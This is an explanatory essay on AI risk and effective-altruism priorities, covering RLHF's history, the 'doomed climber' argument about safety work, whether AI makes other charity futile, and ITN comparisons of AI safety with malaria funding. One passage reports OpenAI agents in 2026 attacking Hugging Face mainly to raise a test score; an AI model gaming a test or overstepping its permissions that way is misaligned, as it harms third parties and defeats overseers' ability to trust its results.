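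*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces the method to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) explains that researchers were then trying to train software agents in games and physics simulators with less human feedback. They began applying the method to language models in 2019, and within a few years it was shaping AI assistants. Christiano later led alignment work at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he joined the company's board in September and shares the fear of AI rapidly improving itself.

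This history fits Aaronson's view of science fairly well. In 2017 dangerous AI was still a distant prospect, but researchers had learning systems to test their ideas on, so they did not have to guess everything about the technology in advance.

It is harder to say how much credit early concern deserves. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF also makes an erratic model more usable by getting it to follow instructions. Companies would have wanted that even if nobody had worried about extinction. Christiano and his colleagues may have brought the method forward by a few years, or may have changed it very little.

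RLHF has not made AI safe, either. According to *Security practices in AI development*, it can adapt a model's behaviour but cannot guarantee safety. RLHF also relies on raters being able to recognise good work, which becomes less likely as models take on tasks that few people can check.

Other early ideas have fared worse. In 2008, one of Aaronson's readers described Yudkowsky's plan to make sure that the first AI to improve itself beyond human intelligence was "Friendly". Ideally, researchers would define its goals exactly in terms of human values, and the rest would be applied computer science. Companies have since built their leading models by training them on huge amounts of data, and nobody has produced the exact definition. The theory may still be useful for a future system, but so far researchers have mostly had to work with models whose goals they cannot specify or read.

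The early warnings have held up better than the early solutions. Russell wrote in 2019 that a machine pursuing a fixed objective would ignore whatever its designers had left out of it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were mainly trying to get a better test score. This fits his warning well, although it could also have been predicted without his work, from the fact that some students cheat on tests.

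### Did early concern start the race?

Some founders of today's AI companies worried about the dangers of AI early on. At a meeting in 2012, according to Firstpost, Elon Musk told DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis that a colony on Mars could protect humanity, and Hassabis replied that a hostile AI could follow people there. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis insisted that it set up an AI ethics board, according to Splinter. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Amodei and several colleagues left it to found Anthropic. Both companies presented safety as part of their purpose.

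Some AI companies now compete to build the technology their founders warned about. In 2023 Aaronson's friends asked him how he could defend OpenAI, which had partnered with Microsoft and provoked Google into the kind of race that people who worried about AI had hoped to avoid. They were glad he was working on safety there but didn't understand why he wasn't more dejected.

Early concern therefore probably influenced who built advanced AI and how they talked about it. It is much less certain that it made advanced AI arrive sooner. Google had the money and the researchers to develop it anyway, and Aaronson attributes most of the progress to scale, which any rich company could have pursued. But investors and talented engineers might have moved more slowly without founders who were convinced that human-level AI was possible. If those founders brought advanced AI forward by even a few years, safety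 researchers lost those years, and Aaronson was right to worry in 2008 that preparations could do more harm than good.

### The doomed climber

Safety work might also increase the danger by succeeding, if it only delays a failure until AI is more powerful. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, compares this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and wants the chalk to improve her grip. It would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

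Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle, since the premises are reasonable but hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, and they ask readers which premise to give up. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments from the argument, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time.

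Optimists think that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The paper argues that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing every disaster requires much more precision than causing one. Others hope to limit the damage when AI fails, but the paper replies that this would depend on the same fallible people.

The last reply is that we should care about the total damage, not only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but we should obviously still do it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but doubt that it fits AI, because we can't be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do.

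The first premise seems the weakest. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI is certain to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The measure halves the chance of a disaster, but any disaster will involve more powerful AI and kill 15,000. Expected deaths fall to 7,500, so the measure is worth having. If the later disaster would kill 30,000, expected deaths rise to 15,000 and the measure does harm. The argument can therefore apply to particular measures, but it applies to safety work in general only if we assume that no measure can do more than postpone a disaster.

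The third premise is easier to believe. For example, RLHF made chatbots polite and useful enough to sell, and the sales helped pay for more powerful models. Cappelen and colleagues warn that seemingly safe AI will attract more funding and so speed up development.

Other measures are less like chalk and more like the handholds the paper also mentions, which are fixed to the rock. They make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. A test that detects a dangerous ability before release could persuade a company to halt development, if the company heeds the result.

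Someone who accepts the whole argument should be wary of funding safety research but has no reason to worry less about AI. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their conclusion might support banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware, which would be like stopping the climber while she is still near the ground.

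## If AI is the iceberg, is all other work futile?

Very little other work is futile, even if AI transforms the world within a decade. People who compare work on malaria or poverty to rearranging deck chairs usually predict either that AI will destroy whatever the work achieves or that AI will soon solve the same problems anyway. A risk of extinction makes most charitable work less valuable, but rarely worthless. If AI goes well, saving a child now could be worth more than it seems, because the child would live to benefit from it.

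Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025) reports that at an effective altruism conference, the group's researchers often heard that AI makes other work futile, from people who had begun to doubt their own projects. One reader objected that the paper addressed the wrong claim, because the main case for AI work is that it outweighs other causes, whether or not it makes them useless. If a donation to AI safety did three times as much good as a donation to malaria nets, the nets would still save lives. Anyone who compares them to deck chairs has to show that they achieve almost nothing.

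### If AI kills everyone

Suppose a net saves a child who would live another 60 years if there were no risk of extinction. Now suppose humanity has a constant 1% chance of dying out each year. The chance that it survives for *t* years is 0.99 multiplied by itself *t* times, and adding up these chances over the child's 60 years gives:

(1 − 0.99⁶⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 45 years

The child therefore loses 15 years on average to the risk. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk and adds a slower project, such as medical research that would help people only between 30 and 60 years from now.

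| Risk of extinction | Years the child can expect | Share of the child's benefit left | Share of the slow project's benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 6 over a century | 57 | 95% | 92% |
| 1% a year | 45 | 75% | 64% |
| 2% a year | 35 | 59% | 41% |
| 50% in ten years' time, otherwise none | 35 | 58% | 50% |
| Certain in ten years' time | 10 | 17% | 0% |

Toby Ord's 1 in 6 estimate covers existential risk from all sources over a century. In *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, the charity Giving What We Can replies that this is only about 0.2% a year. A constant 1% a year is much more pessimistic, since it implies a 63% chance of extinction within a century.

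Even if extinction in ten years were certain, the child would still have ten years of life. At about $4,100 per death prevented, a year of life would cost $410 instead of $68. That is much worse value, but few parents would call those ten years pointless. A project that relieves severe pain this month would lose almost none of its value.

Rethink Priorities notes that a worldwide nuclear war would also wipe out most of what charities achieve, yet hardly anyone wants to abandon all other work to prevent one. AI may be more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. A higher risk lowers the expected value of other work, but that value would fall to zero only if extinction were certain.

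A project whose benefits take decades can lose much of its estimated value if AI might transform society first. For example, most of the estimated benefit of treating children for intestinal worms comes decades later, when they earn more as adults. GiveWell discounts that income by 4% a year, partly because some upheaval might prevent it. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 post about transformative AI (AI that changes the whole economy and society), argued that 4% was too low because such an upheaval could easily come by 2040. Raising the rate to 7% would cut the estimated value of deworming by about 45%.

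Other reviewers wanted smaller changes. SoGive, which analyses charities, tentatively recommended a discount rate of 4.8%, which would cut the value of deworming by about 15%. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) preferred 4.3% and stressed how uncertain any such figure is.

The 7% rate is too high if transformative AI doesn't destroy the benefits. One reader of the 2022 post pointed out that AI might take years to have much effect on the poorest countries, and that only extinction or a global catastrophe should reduce the value of saving a life. But GiveWell may discount too little when it evaluates nets. According to *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, GiveWell applies no discount to the deaths a charity prevents, so its estimates leave out the lost years in the table.

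### If AI solves the problems

If AI ended malaria in ten years and the disease kept killing about 600,000 people a year until then, about six million people would die in the meantime. A bed net lasts about three years, as a Rethink Priorities reader pointed out, so AI would have to end malaria almost immediately to make a net bought today useless.

The children who survive could also benefit from AI. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years and an 80% chance that it extends a rescued child's remaining life from 60 years to 80. The child can then expect to live another 66 years (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 80), compared with 60 without AI. Someone who believes in both the danger and the promise of AI could reasonably value malaria nets more than someone who ignores AI.

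A solution may also exist without reaching the people who need it. Nets prevent malaria cheaply, but people still die of it because there is too little money to deliver the nets. Rethink Priorities makes the same point about HIV. Excellent treatments exist, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The group cites an estimate that political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

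Mousa, who works on global health at Coefficient Giving, raised similar concerns in a June 2026 call for grant proposals. AI might compress decades of medical discovery into a few years, but clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing could remain slow. AI could also make poor countries poorer by automating the remote work they sell abroad. Some useful preparations, such as building the capacity to run trials in those countries, take a long time, so the prospect of powerful AI is a reason to start them now.

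Problems with powerful defenders are even harder for AI to solve. Rethink Priorities observes that there is "no Big Malaria" to use AI to protect the disease, whereas meat companies can use it to make factory farming more profitable. One reader thought AI could design cheap meat substitutes and companies could build the factories within a couple of years. The group agreed that construction might be quick but expected law and culture to be bigger obstacles. Plentiful, cheap substitutes might change people's habits, but nobody knows how quickly.

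The prediction that AI will solve everything also weakens the case for working on AI safety. If future AI systems will do better research than people on every subject, they may do better safety research too. Someone can reply that safety has to come first, because nobody will benefit from AI's research if AI kills everyone first. This is a good reason to fund safety work early, but that work won't save children who would otherwise die of malaria next year.

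### Should donors give faster?

A donor who expects AI to change the world soon may do more good by giving this year than in 2040. ScienceMon (2025) made this argument in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. ScienceMon, a biologist working on lung disease, had no skills to offer AI safety but had pledged to give to charity. If superintelligence went horribly, the biologist would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need much help. Both outcomes were reasons to give generously to global health now.

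Caleb Maresca replied that there were outcomes in between. AI could replace most human labour and make existing wealth more important, leaving billions of people without jobs or savings. Donors who had invested their money would then have more to give, and more people would need it. Tristan Cook thought it more likely that money would stop being useful, either because people had lost control or because the world had become too strange for it to matter. Neither had much evidence, but waiting to give is worthwhile only if donors survive, keep their wealth and can still use it to help.

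Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, had already modelled the choice between quick and slow projects. In his example, quick projects do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. So if a slow project does 1 unit of good in its first year and 20 in total, a quick one does 5, all in the first year. The quick project would be better if AI arrived after a year and wiped out all later benefits, but a donor should choose it only if that is at least 79% likely, since 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 20 is about 5. With Cook's figures, a moderate chance of this narrows the advantage of slow projects but is not enough reason to abandon them.

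Jackson Wagner thought it "almost seems like parody" for a big funder to become convinced that AI was about to transform the world and respond by rushing out short-term aid. Such a funder could try to influence the transformation instead. He later told ScienceMon that he had not meant to scold individual donors. Cook agreed that dumping money at the last minute was a bit silly, but still thought spending at a higher rate made sense.

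One of the largest funders is expanding its work on both AI and global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from the $175 million the funder had promised for the year. The main reason was that it expected other donors to give much more in future, so it wanted to fund good projects now and help charities grow. A secondary reason was that powerful AI, if it arrives safely, could make the world so much richer that there is less need for aid later. The funder spent more on global health partly because it takes AI seriously, which is the opposite of what the futility claim recommends.

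The main reason could be wrong. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that the expected donations depend on very volatile assets and might never appear. There are also ordinary reasons to spend slowly. In 2024 GiveWell began spreading its grants over a longer period, because good programmes can take years to find and expand, and it wanted to have money left when they were ready. A donor who gives early because of AI should therefore check when the money will reach people. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* notes that some donations wait for a later project, and that part of a three-year grant for nets pays for future deliveries.

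### Treating AI as a permanent emergency

People can accept all these calculations and still feel that anything except AI safety is a distraction. Several people who worry about AI have argued that this feeling leads to bad decisions.

Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, argues that whether to drop other work in an emergency depends on how long it will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep may help with a problem that has to be solved in five hours, but not with one that will take a year. And if nobody knows the solution, people should protect their health, friendships, curiosity and other general strengths, because they can't tell which they will need. After the collision, the Titanic's crew had less than three hours and knew that filling the lifeboats would save lives, so it made sense to drop everything else.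 Salamon thought the most dangerous period for AI could be two years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had a reliable plan for making AI safe.

Urgency can also stop people from changing their minds. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* (2025) describes a researcher who was fairly sure that AI would turn out safe without special effort. Colleagues kept replying that he couldn't be more than 99% sure, so he should keep working because of the remaining 1%. The post accepts that a 1% chance of catastrophe is very serious, but says people should at least reconsider their plans when their top priority becomes a hundred times less important. A reader objected that few experts are so optimistic. That is a good reason to doubt the researcher's estimate, but his colleagues' argument would have kept him working even if the estimate was right.

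In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Schmied (2026) adds that people often don't know whether their work helps or harms. The harder they push themselves, the more they want to believe it is useful and the less time they have to check. This worry applies especially to AI safety, since some early work may have helped companies build powerful AI sooner.

Panic may not even produce useful action. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a campaigner complains that frightened supporters hope for a viral video and accuse her of complacency for planning three to six years ahead. *Cutting AI safety down to size* warns that exaggerated urgency drives listeners away and burns campaigners out. These are impressions from people inside the movement. Nobody has measured how common these problems are, and some people do their best work under pressure.

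People have planned for the end too confidently before. Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, which worked on American nuclear strategy, skipped their retirement contributions because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. Rethink Priorities quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Their fear of nuclear war was reasonable, and their error does not show that people who fear AI are wrong too. But anyone who abandoned medicine or farming in 1951 because of Russell's prediction would have made a serious mistake.

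### When the futility claim is true

A project outside AI is futile if its benefits are almost certain to come too late. That requires near certainty either that humanity will go extinct before the project helps anyone or that AI will help the same people just as well by then. Someone who is sure that the world will end in ten years should not start medical research that will take thirty, but still has a reason to buy malaria nets, which start working the night a family hangs them up.

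Such certainty also makes it hard to recommend AI safety instead. If nobody can prevent the catastrophe, safety work is futile too, and relieving suffering in the time that remains is one of the few useful things people can do. Wagner acknowledged this when he wrote that short-term charities look "pretty good" to someone who thinks doom is effectively certain. But if people can prevent the catastrophe, extinction isn't certain, and a child saved from malaria today may have a long life ahead.

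## How do cause prioritisation frameworks compare AI risk with other problems?

Cause prioritisation frameworks estimate how much good one more dollar or worker would do on each problem. Under moderate assumptions, AI risk ranks well above malaria, but the uncertainty is large enough to reverse the order. The comparison is also changing quickly, because funding for AI safety has roughly tripled in a year.

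*Cause prioritisation* means comparing whole problems, before comparing particular projects, to decide where resources do the most good. For example, a donor might first choose between malaria and AI risk, then look for a charity. Effective altruists usually use the *ITN framework*, which compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### The formula

EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the three factors exact definitions:

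- **Importance** is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- **Tractability** is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percent increase in resources from each extra dollar.

Multiplying them gives:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

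When the fractions are multiplied, "% solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel out, leaving the marginal value of a dollar. Suppose solving 1% of a problem saves 1,000 lives, a 1% increase in resources solves 0.5% of it, and $1 million increases resources by 2%. The $1 million then saves 1,000 × 0.5 × 2 = 1,000 lives.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned the three factors into scores in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Two extra points on a factor mean a tenfold increase in that factor, so people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, which puts factory farming about seven points ahead on neglectedness.

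### AI risk and malaria side by side

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, and the world spent $3.9 billion fighting it, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*. We can estimate its tractability from African leaders' warning, reported in Zawya's *Declining funding undermines Africa’s vision to eliminate malaria*, that a 30% cut in funding could cause 397,000 extra deaths by 2030. Over five years that is about 80,000 a year, or 13% of the current toll. A 30% cut reverses about half a doubling, so if each doubling of funding prevents the same share of deaths, one more would prevent about 25%.

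If the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers is treated as the chance that AI kills everyone alive, the expected death toll is 410 million. Philanthropic funders expect to spend about $1.85 billion on AI safety in 2026. The tractability figure is a guess that doubling one year's spending would remove 1% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill were slightly more hopeful, assuming that $1 billion would remove at least 1%.

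| Input | Malaria | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake | 610,000 a year | 410 million (82 million to 820 million) |
| Share solved by doubling one year's money | 25% (10% to 100%) | 1% (0.1% to 10%) |
| Share solved by a 1% increase | 0.36% | 0.014% |
| Cost of a 1% increase | $39 million | $18.5 million (up to $50 million) |
| Lives saved by a 1% increase | 2,200 | 59,000 |
| **Cost per life saved** | **$18,000 ($4,500 to $45,000)** | **$310 ($16 to $42,000)** |

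The range for lives at stake from AI corresponds to a risk of 1% to 10%. The $50 million allows for total spending of $5 billion, in case companies and governments do a lot of their own safety work. The range for malaria's tractability comes from *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which suggests that doubling the resources for an easy problem might reduce its damage by 10% to 100%, compared with about 1% for a slow one.

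On the middle figures, AI work saves a life for less than a fiftieth of what malaria work costs, and for about a thirteenth of the $4,100 used for nets in the break-even calculation. But the most pessimistic figure for AI is far higher than $4,100 a life, and the ranges in the table overlap.

Most of the range for AI comes from tractability, which varies by a factor of 100 in the table, while the risk varies by a factor of ten and the money by less than three.

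*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a way to check guesses about tractability. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, for the same 10% chance. The post argues that humanity could do better than that on most solvable problems, such as starting a colony on Mars.

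By the same reasoning, someone who chooses the 0.1% figure for AI risk must believe that a thousandfold increase would remove only about 1% of the danger. That sounds too pessimistic, though a low figure is easier to defend because the table increases spending for only one year. And if nobody can make very powerful AI safe, no amount of extra research will help.

### When does neglect matter?

A dollar goes further on a neglected problem only if returns diminish as spending grows. They usually do, because people take the best opportunities first. Vaccinating children works extremely well, for example, but governments and large foundations already put so much into it that 80,000 Hours thinks it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

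Cause prioritisation frameworks usually assume that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Under this assumption, an extra $1 million does a hundred times as much in a field that spends $10 million a year as in an equally important and tractable field that spends $1 billion.

GiveWell's recent growth shows returns diminishing more slowly than that. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts that GiveWell's grants will rise from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026. GiveWell has lowered its minimum standard for a grant from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. If doubling its grants halved the value of the next dollar, the standard would now be about 3.3 times. The comparison is rough, because GiveWell also doubled its research staff, from 38 to 79 in two years, and cuts in foreign aid left more good programmes short of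 money.

If returns are constant, neglect makes no difference to the value of more work. A charity that gives $1,000 to each poor family, and has far more families to help than it can fund, does as much good with its thousandth gift as with its first. In the formula, a rise in tractability exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness. A version by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, described on the EA Forum, replaces neglectedness with *leverage*, which is how existing work affects the value of more work. Their version also covers constant and increasing returns.

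Neglect can even count against a problem if work on it yields no benefit until a minimum effort has been made. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and helps nobody until it is finished. Another $10 million completes the drug if others have already given $990 million, but covers only 1% of the cost if they have given nothing. A reader of *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* objected in 2017 that the official definition makes such a drug look ten times more solvable whenever its funding rises tenfold.

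Some work on AI risk may have a threshold like this. A treaty to limit dangerous AI might achieve very little until the United States and China both sign. But people rarely know where a threshold is, so each extra dollar has some chance of crossing it. This makes the problem behave more like one with diminishing returns.

People may also have a good reason to neglect a problem. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of ill health, but few institutes study how to prevent it. 80,000 Hours accepts that this is partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Andrew Ng similarly said that he didn't work on evil AI because he could see nothing productive to do about it.

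There are also bad reasons to neglect AI risk. Future generations cannot vote or pay for their own protection. A company that delays a model to make it safer bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Neglect for reasons like these does suggest that there is still useful work to do.

### How neglected is AI risk now?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders. Their AI safety grants came to about $570 million in 2025 and should reach about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and several figures are estimates. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, for example, is a guess about a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. The totals exclude spending by governments and AI companies themselves.

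| Field | Money per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Grants from 13 philanthropic funders |
| Present AI harms | No comparable total | Ten foundations announced over $200 million in 2023, with no timetable |
| Malaria | $3.9 billion in 2024 | Worldwide funding from governments and donors |
| Global health | About $300 billion | An older, rounded figure for all diseases |
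| Climate change | $500 billion to $1 trillion | Implied by a comparison with spending on pandemics |
| Building AI | Up to $740 billion in 2026 | All capital spending by four technology companies |

The climate figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, which says that $1–2 billion a year goes to preventing engineered pandemics, one five-hundredth of what goes to climate change. Much of the climate money probably buys power plants and equipment that will earn a return, so it is not directly comparable with grants.

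Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026. Not all of it is for AI, but the total is about 400 times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety. The speed at which the companies are building may be a reason for urgency. However, the ratio does not enter the formula, which counts only resources that go towards solving the problem.

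The number of people working on AI risk is harder to estimate. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, around 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. This count excludes many academics and Chinese research groups, but includes 30 people at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on present AI harms. 80,000 Hours gives a looser figure of fewer than 10,000 people working to reduce the risks from AI.

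The boundary is even harder to draw among companies' own staff, because the companies have no common definition of safety work and much of it, like training a chatbot to follow instructions, also improves the product. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, whereas the count of 1,100 includes only 25 people there.

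AI risk still gets far fewer resources than climate change or global health as a whole. But it gets about half as much money as malaria, and it is no longer obviously more neglected than present AI harms. Spread over five years, the ten foundations' $200 million would be $40 million a year, a small fraction of the grants for AI safety. Regulators, courts and companies' moderation teams also deal with present harms, and nobody seems to have added up what they spend.

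Funding for AI safety has grown about 200-fold since 2017, when the whole field spent around $9 million. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that in 2016, 80,000 Hours rated AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries. If each doubling of funding solves the same share of the problem and nothing else had changed, 200-fold growth would have reduced a thousandfold advantage to about fivefold. Other things have changed, since many experts now expect powerful AI sooner, but the 2016 ratio is still out of date because AI safety is much less neglected than it was then.

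*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that new philanthropic wealth could support $37–100 billion of giving a year across all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field's budget would at least double.

### Jaan Tallinn's argument

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became one of the first large donors to work on AI risk because he thought he could make more difference there than on other problems. In *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks*, Krakovna (2015) quotes him as saying that people should pay attention to areas where they expect their marginal impact to be highest. He called inequality and global warming very important, but said, "I couldn't make a significant difference in these areas."

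The argument was strong in 2015. Even in 2017, a $9 million gift would have doubled annual spending on AI safety, but it would have barely changed spending on climate change.

But someone who makes a visible difference to one problem might do more good by working on another. Tallinn is providing $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main grant round. Spent on malaria nets at $4,100 a life, that money would save about 8,300 people. This would reduce one year's malaria deaths by only 1.4%, yet few donors will ever do as much good. The framework corrects for this by multiplying the share of a problem that someone solves by the problem's importance.

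Tallinn's gift is now less than 2% of the AI safety money that Manifund lists, so the argument that the field is neglected is weaker than it was. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the fund's money went to AI in 2025. Tallinn can still look for neglected work within the field, and his stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. If other donors avoid these because they are politically awkward, his money may do more good there than the size of the field suggests.

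### How organisations rank AI

80,000 Hours ranks the loss of control over AI first on its current list of problems, followed by people using AI to seize power and then catastrophic pandemics. War between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change rank lower. It has ranked AI and pandemics at the top since 2016, but in April 2025 it decided to focus on the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI.

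The list is therefore better evidence about how 80,000 Hours ranks AI problems against each other than about how AI compares with malaria today. The organisation warns that its views on other subjects are unlikely to stay current. If a new vaccine or a collapse in aid made global health much more pressing, 80,000 Hours might be slow to notice.

80,000 Hours says its ranking depends on the beliefs that powerful AI could arrive soon, that preventing catastrophes should come first, that future generations count, and that uncertain projects can be worth funding. Without those beliefs, factory farming and global health would rise in the ranking, and global health might come top for someone who also gave no weight to animals. But 80,000 Hours thinks AI could plausibly stay near the top even for someone who cares only about people alive today, if transformative AI might arrive by 2030.

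Coefficient Giving's spending is better evidence of its priorities than a list would be. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These commitments include its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

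Coefficient Giving's largest grant for any cause is for malaria nets. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it would provide $212 million of the $276 million for nets in Congo, with GiveWell contributing the rest. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving also plans by default to donate its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds.

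Within global health, Coefficient Giving directly compares the value of the next dollar. If one set of programmes has a higher minimum standard than another, moving money to it does more good at no extra cost. Coefficient Giving estimated in July that its own new standard was about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, below GiveWell's 6, and gave this as the main reason for sending so much of its extra money to GiveWell. It can make this comparison because health programmes share a common unit, such as a year of healthy life. No measurement puts AI safety on the same scale, and dividing a budget between global health and AI safety involves worldview diversification, which means splitting the money among several sets of moral and empirical assumptions.

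GiveWell does not rank AI risk. It concentrates on global health, where it can measure results. GiveWell (2026) describes a study in Burkina Faso, where parents receive malaria medicine to give their children over three days. Surveys suggest that most children get every dose, but parents may misremember or feel pressure to say they gave every dose, so GiveWell is paying researchers to visit about 1,500 households and test the children's blood for the drugs.

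Work on preventing extinction can't be tested in this way. GiveWell's silence on AI therefore reflects its method and specialism, and doesn't imply that it judges the risk to be small. The ITN framework came from people at GiveWell who wanted to consider causes that its usual method could not assess.

### False precision and double counting

The formula is true by definition, because the middle terms always cancel. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this makes it a useful definition, but that it can't by itself show how promising future work is. The result depends entirely on the estimates people put in, and in the AI example those estimates allow the cost per life to vary by a factor of about 2,700.

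80,000 Hours tells readers to take the total scores with "a lot of salt". It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. By that standard, AI's advantage of about 3.5 points over malaria in the table is suggestive at best, and its 2.2-point advantage over nets is a close call.

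Scores also mislead if people count the same fact twice. Someone might give AI risk a high score for neglectedness because few people work on it, and then a high score for tractability because few people have tried the easy projects. The exact definitions are meant to prevent this, but they can only do so if the factors use the same total for resources.

Suppose doubling the $1.85 billion of philanthropic money would remove 1% of AI risk. A critic then points out that total spending is $5 billion if companies' safety teams are included. Doubling that total would take an extra $5 billion, so the tractability figure should rise to about 2.7%. If the critic leaves it at 1%, AI work looks 2.7 times less effective, even though an extra dollar would achieve as much as before.

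### Problems or projects?

Donors fund projects, and the best project on a problem can be much better than the average one. In the malaria example, the cost under the framework would be about $4,500 per life saved even if doubling the money ended malaria deaths. GiveWell expects the Congo nets to do better, at $4,100 per death prevented, partly because malaria is so deadly in Congo.

AI safety projects also vary in how much good they do. A donor might fund an audit that stops a dangerous release or a paper that nobody reads. A well-chosen malaria project could therefore do more good than a poor AI project, even if work on AI risk does more good on average.

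A problem's rank can also depend on how people define it. 80,000 Hours notes that narrow problems tend to rank higher than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health, and health in Kenya more pressing than health in Costa Rica. Someone could make AI risk look more pressing by counting only the most promising research, or less pressing by including every project with "safety" in its title. Separating AI risk from present AI harms is partly a choice of this kind, since the two overlap.

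For someone choosing a career, ability may matter more than the choice of problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. A gifted malaria researcher who became a mediocre AI researcher could easily lose more impact than they would gain, by the framework's estimate, from switching problems.

### Politics and institutions

Giving more money to existing programmes is only one way to solve a problem. A reader of *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) raised an old debate among development economists about whether aid should fund programmes that researchers can test in trials or promote wider economic growth. A government that adopted better economic policies might do more for its people's health than any charity, but nobody can randomly assign policies to countries.

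Malaria funding shows how much politics matters. Premium Times' *WHO, Africa CDC warn of widening malaria funding gap in Africa* (2026) reports that malaria control needs about $9.3 billion a year and gets about 56% of its funding from external donors. The funding gap grew from $2.6 billion in 2019 to $5.4 billion in 2024. Zawya reports that, according to African leaders, official aid for health in Africa has fallen by 70% in four years.

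Suppose a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of governments restoring $1 billion for malaria by five percentage points. The campaign would bring in $50 million in expectation, enough to save about 2,800 people at the average cost in the table. Spending the $10 million on nets instead would save about 2,400. But if the campaign raised the chance by only two points, the nets would save more than twice as many people as the campaign. A donor would struggle to tell in advance whether the campaign would add five points or two.

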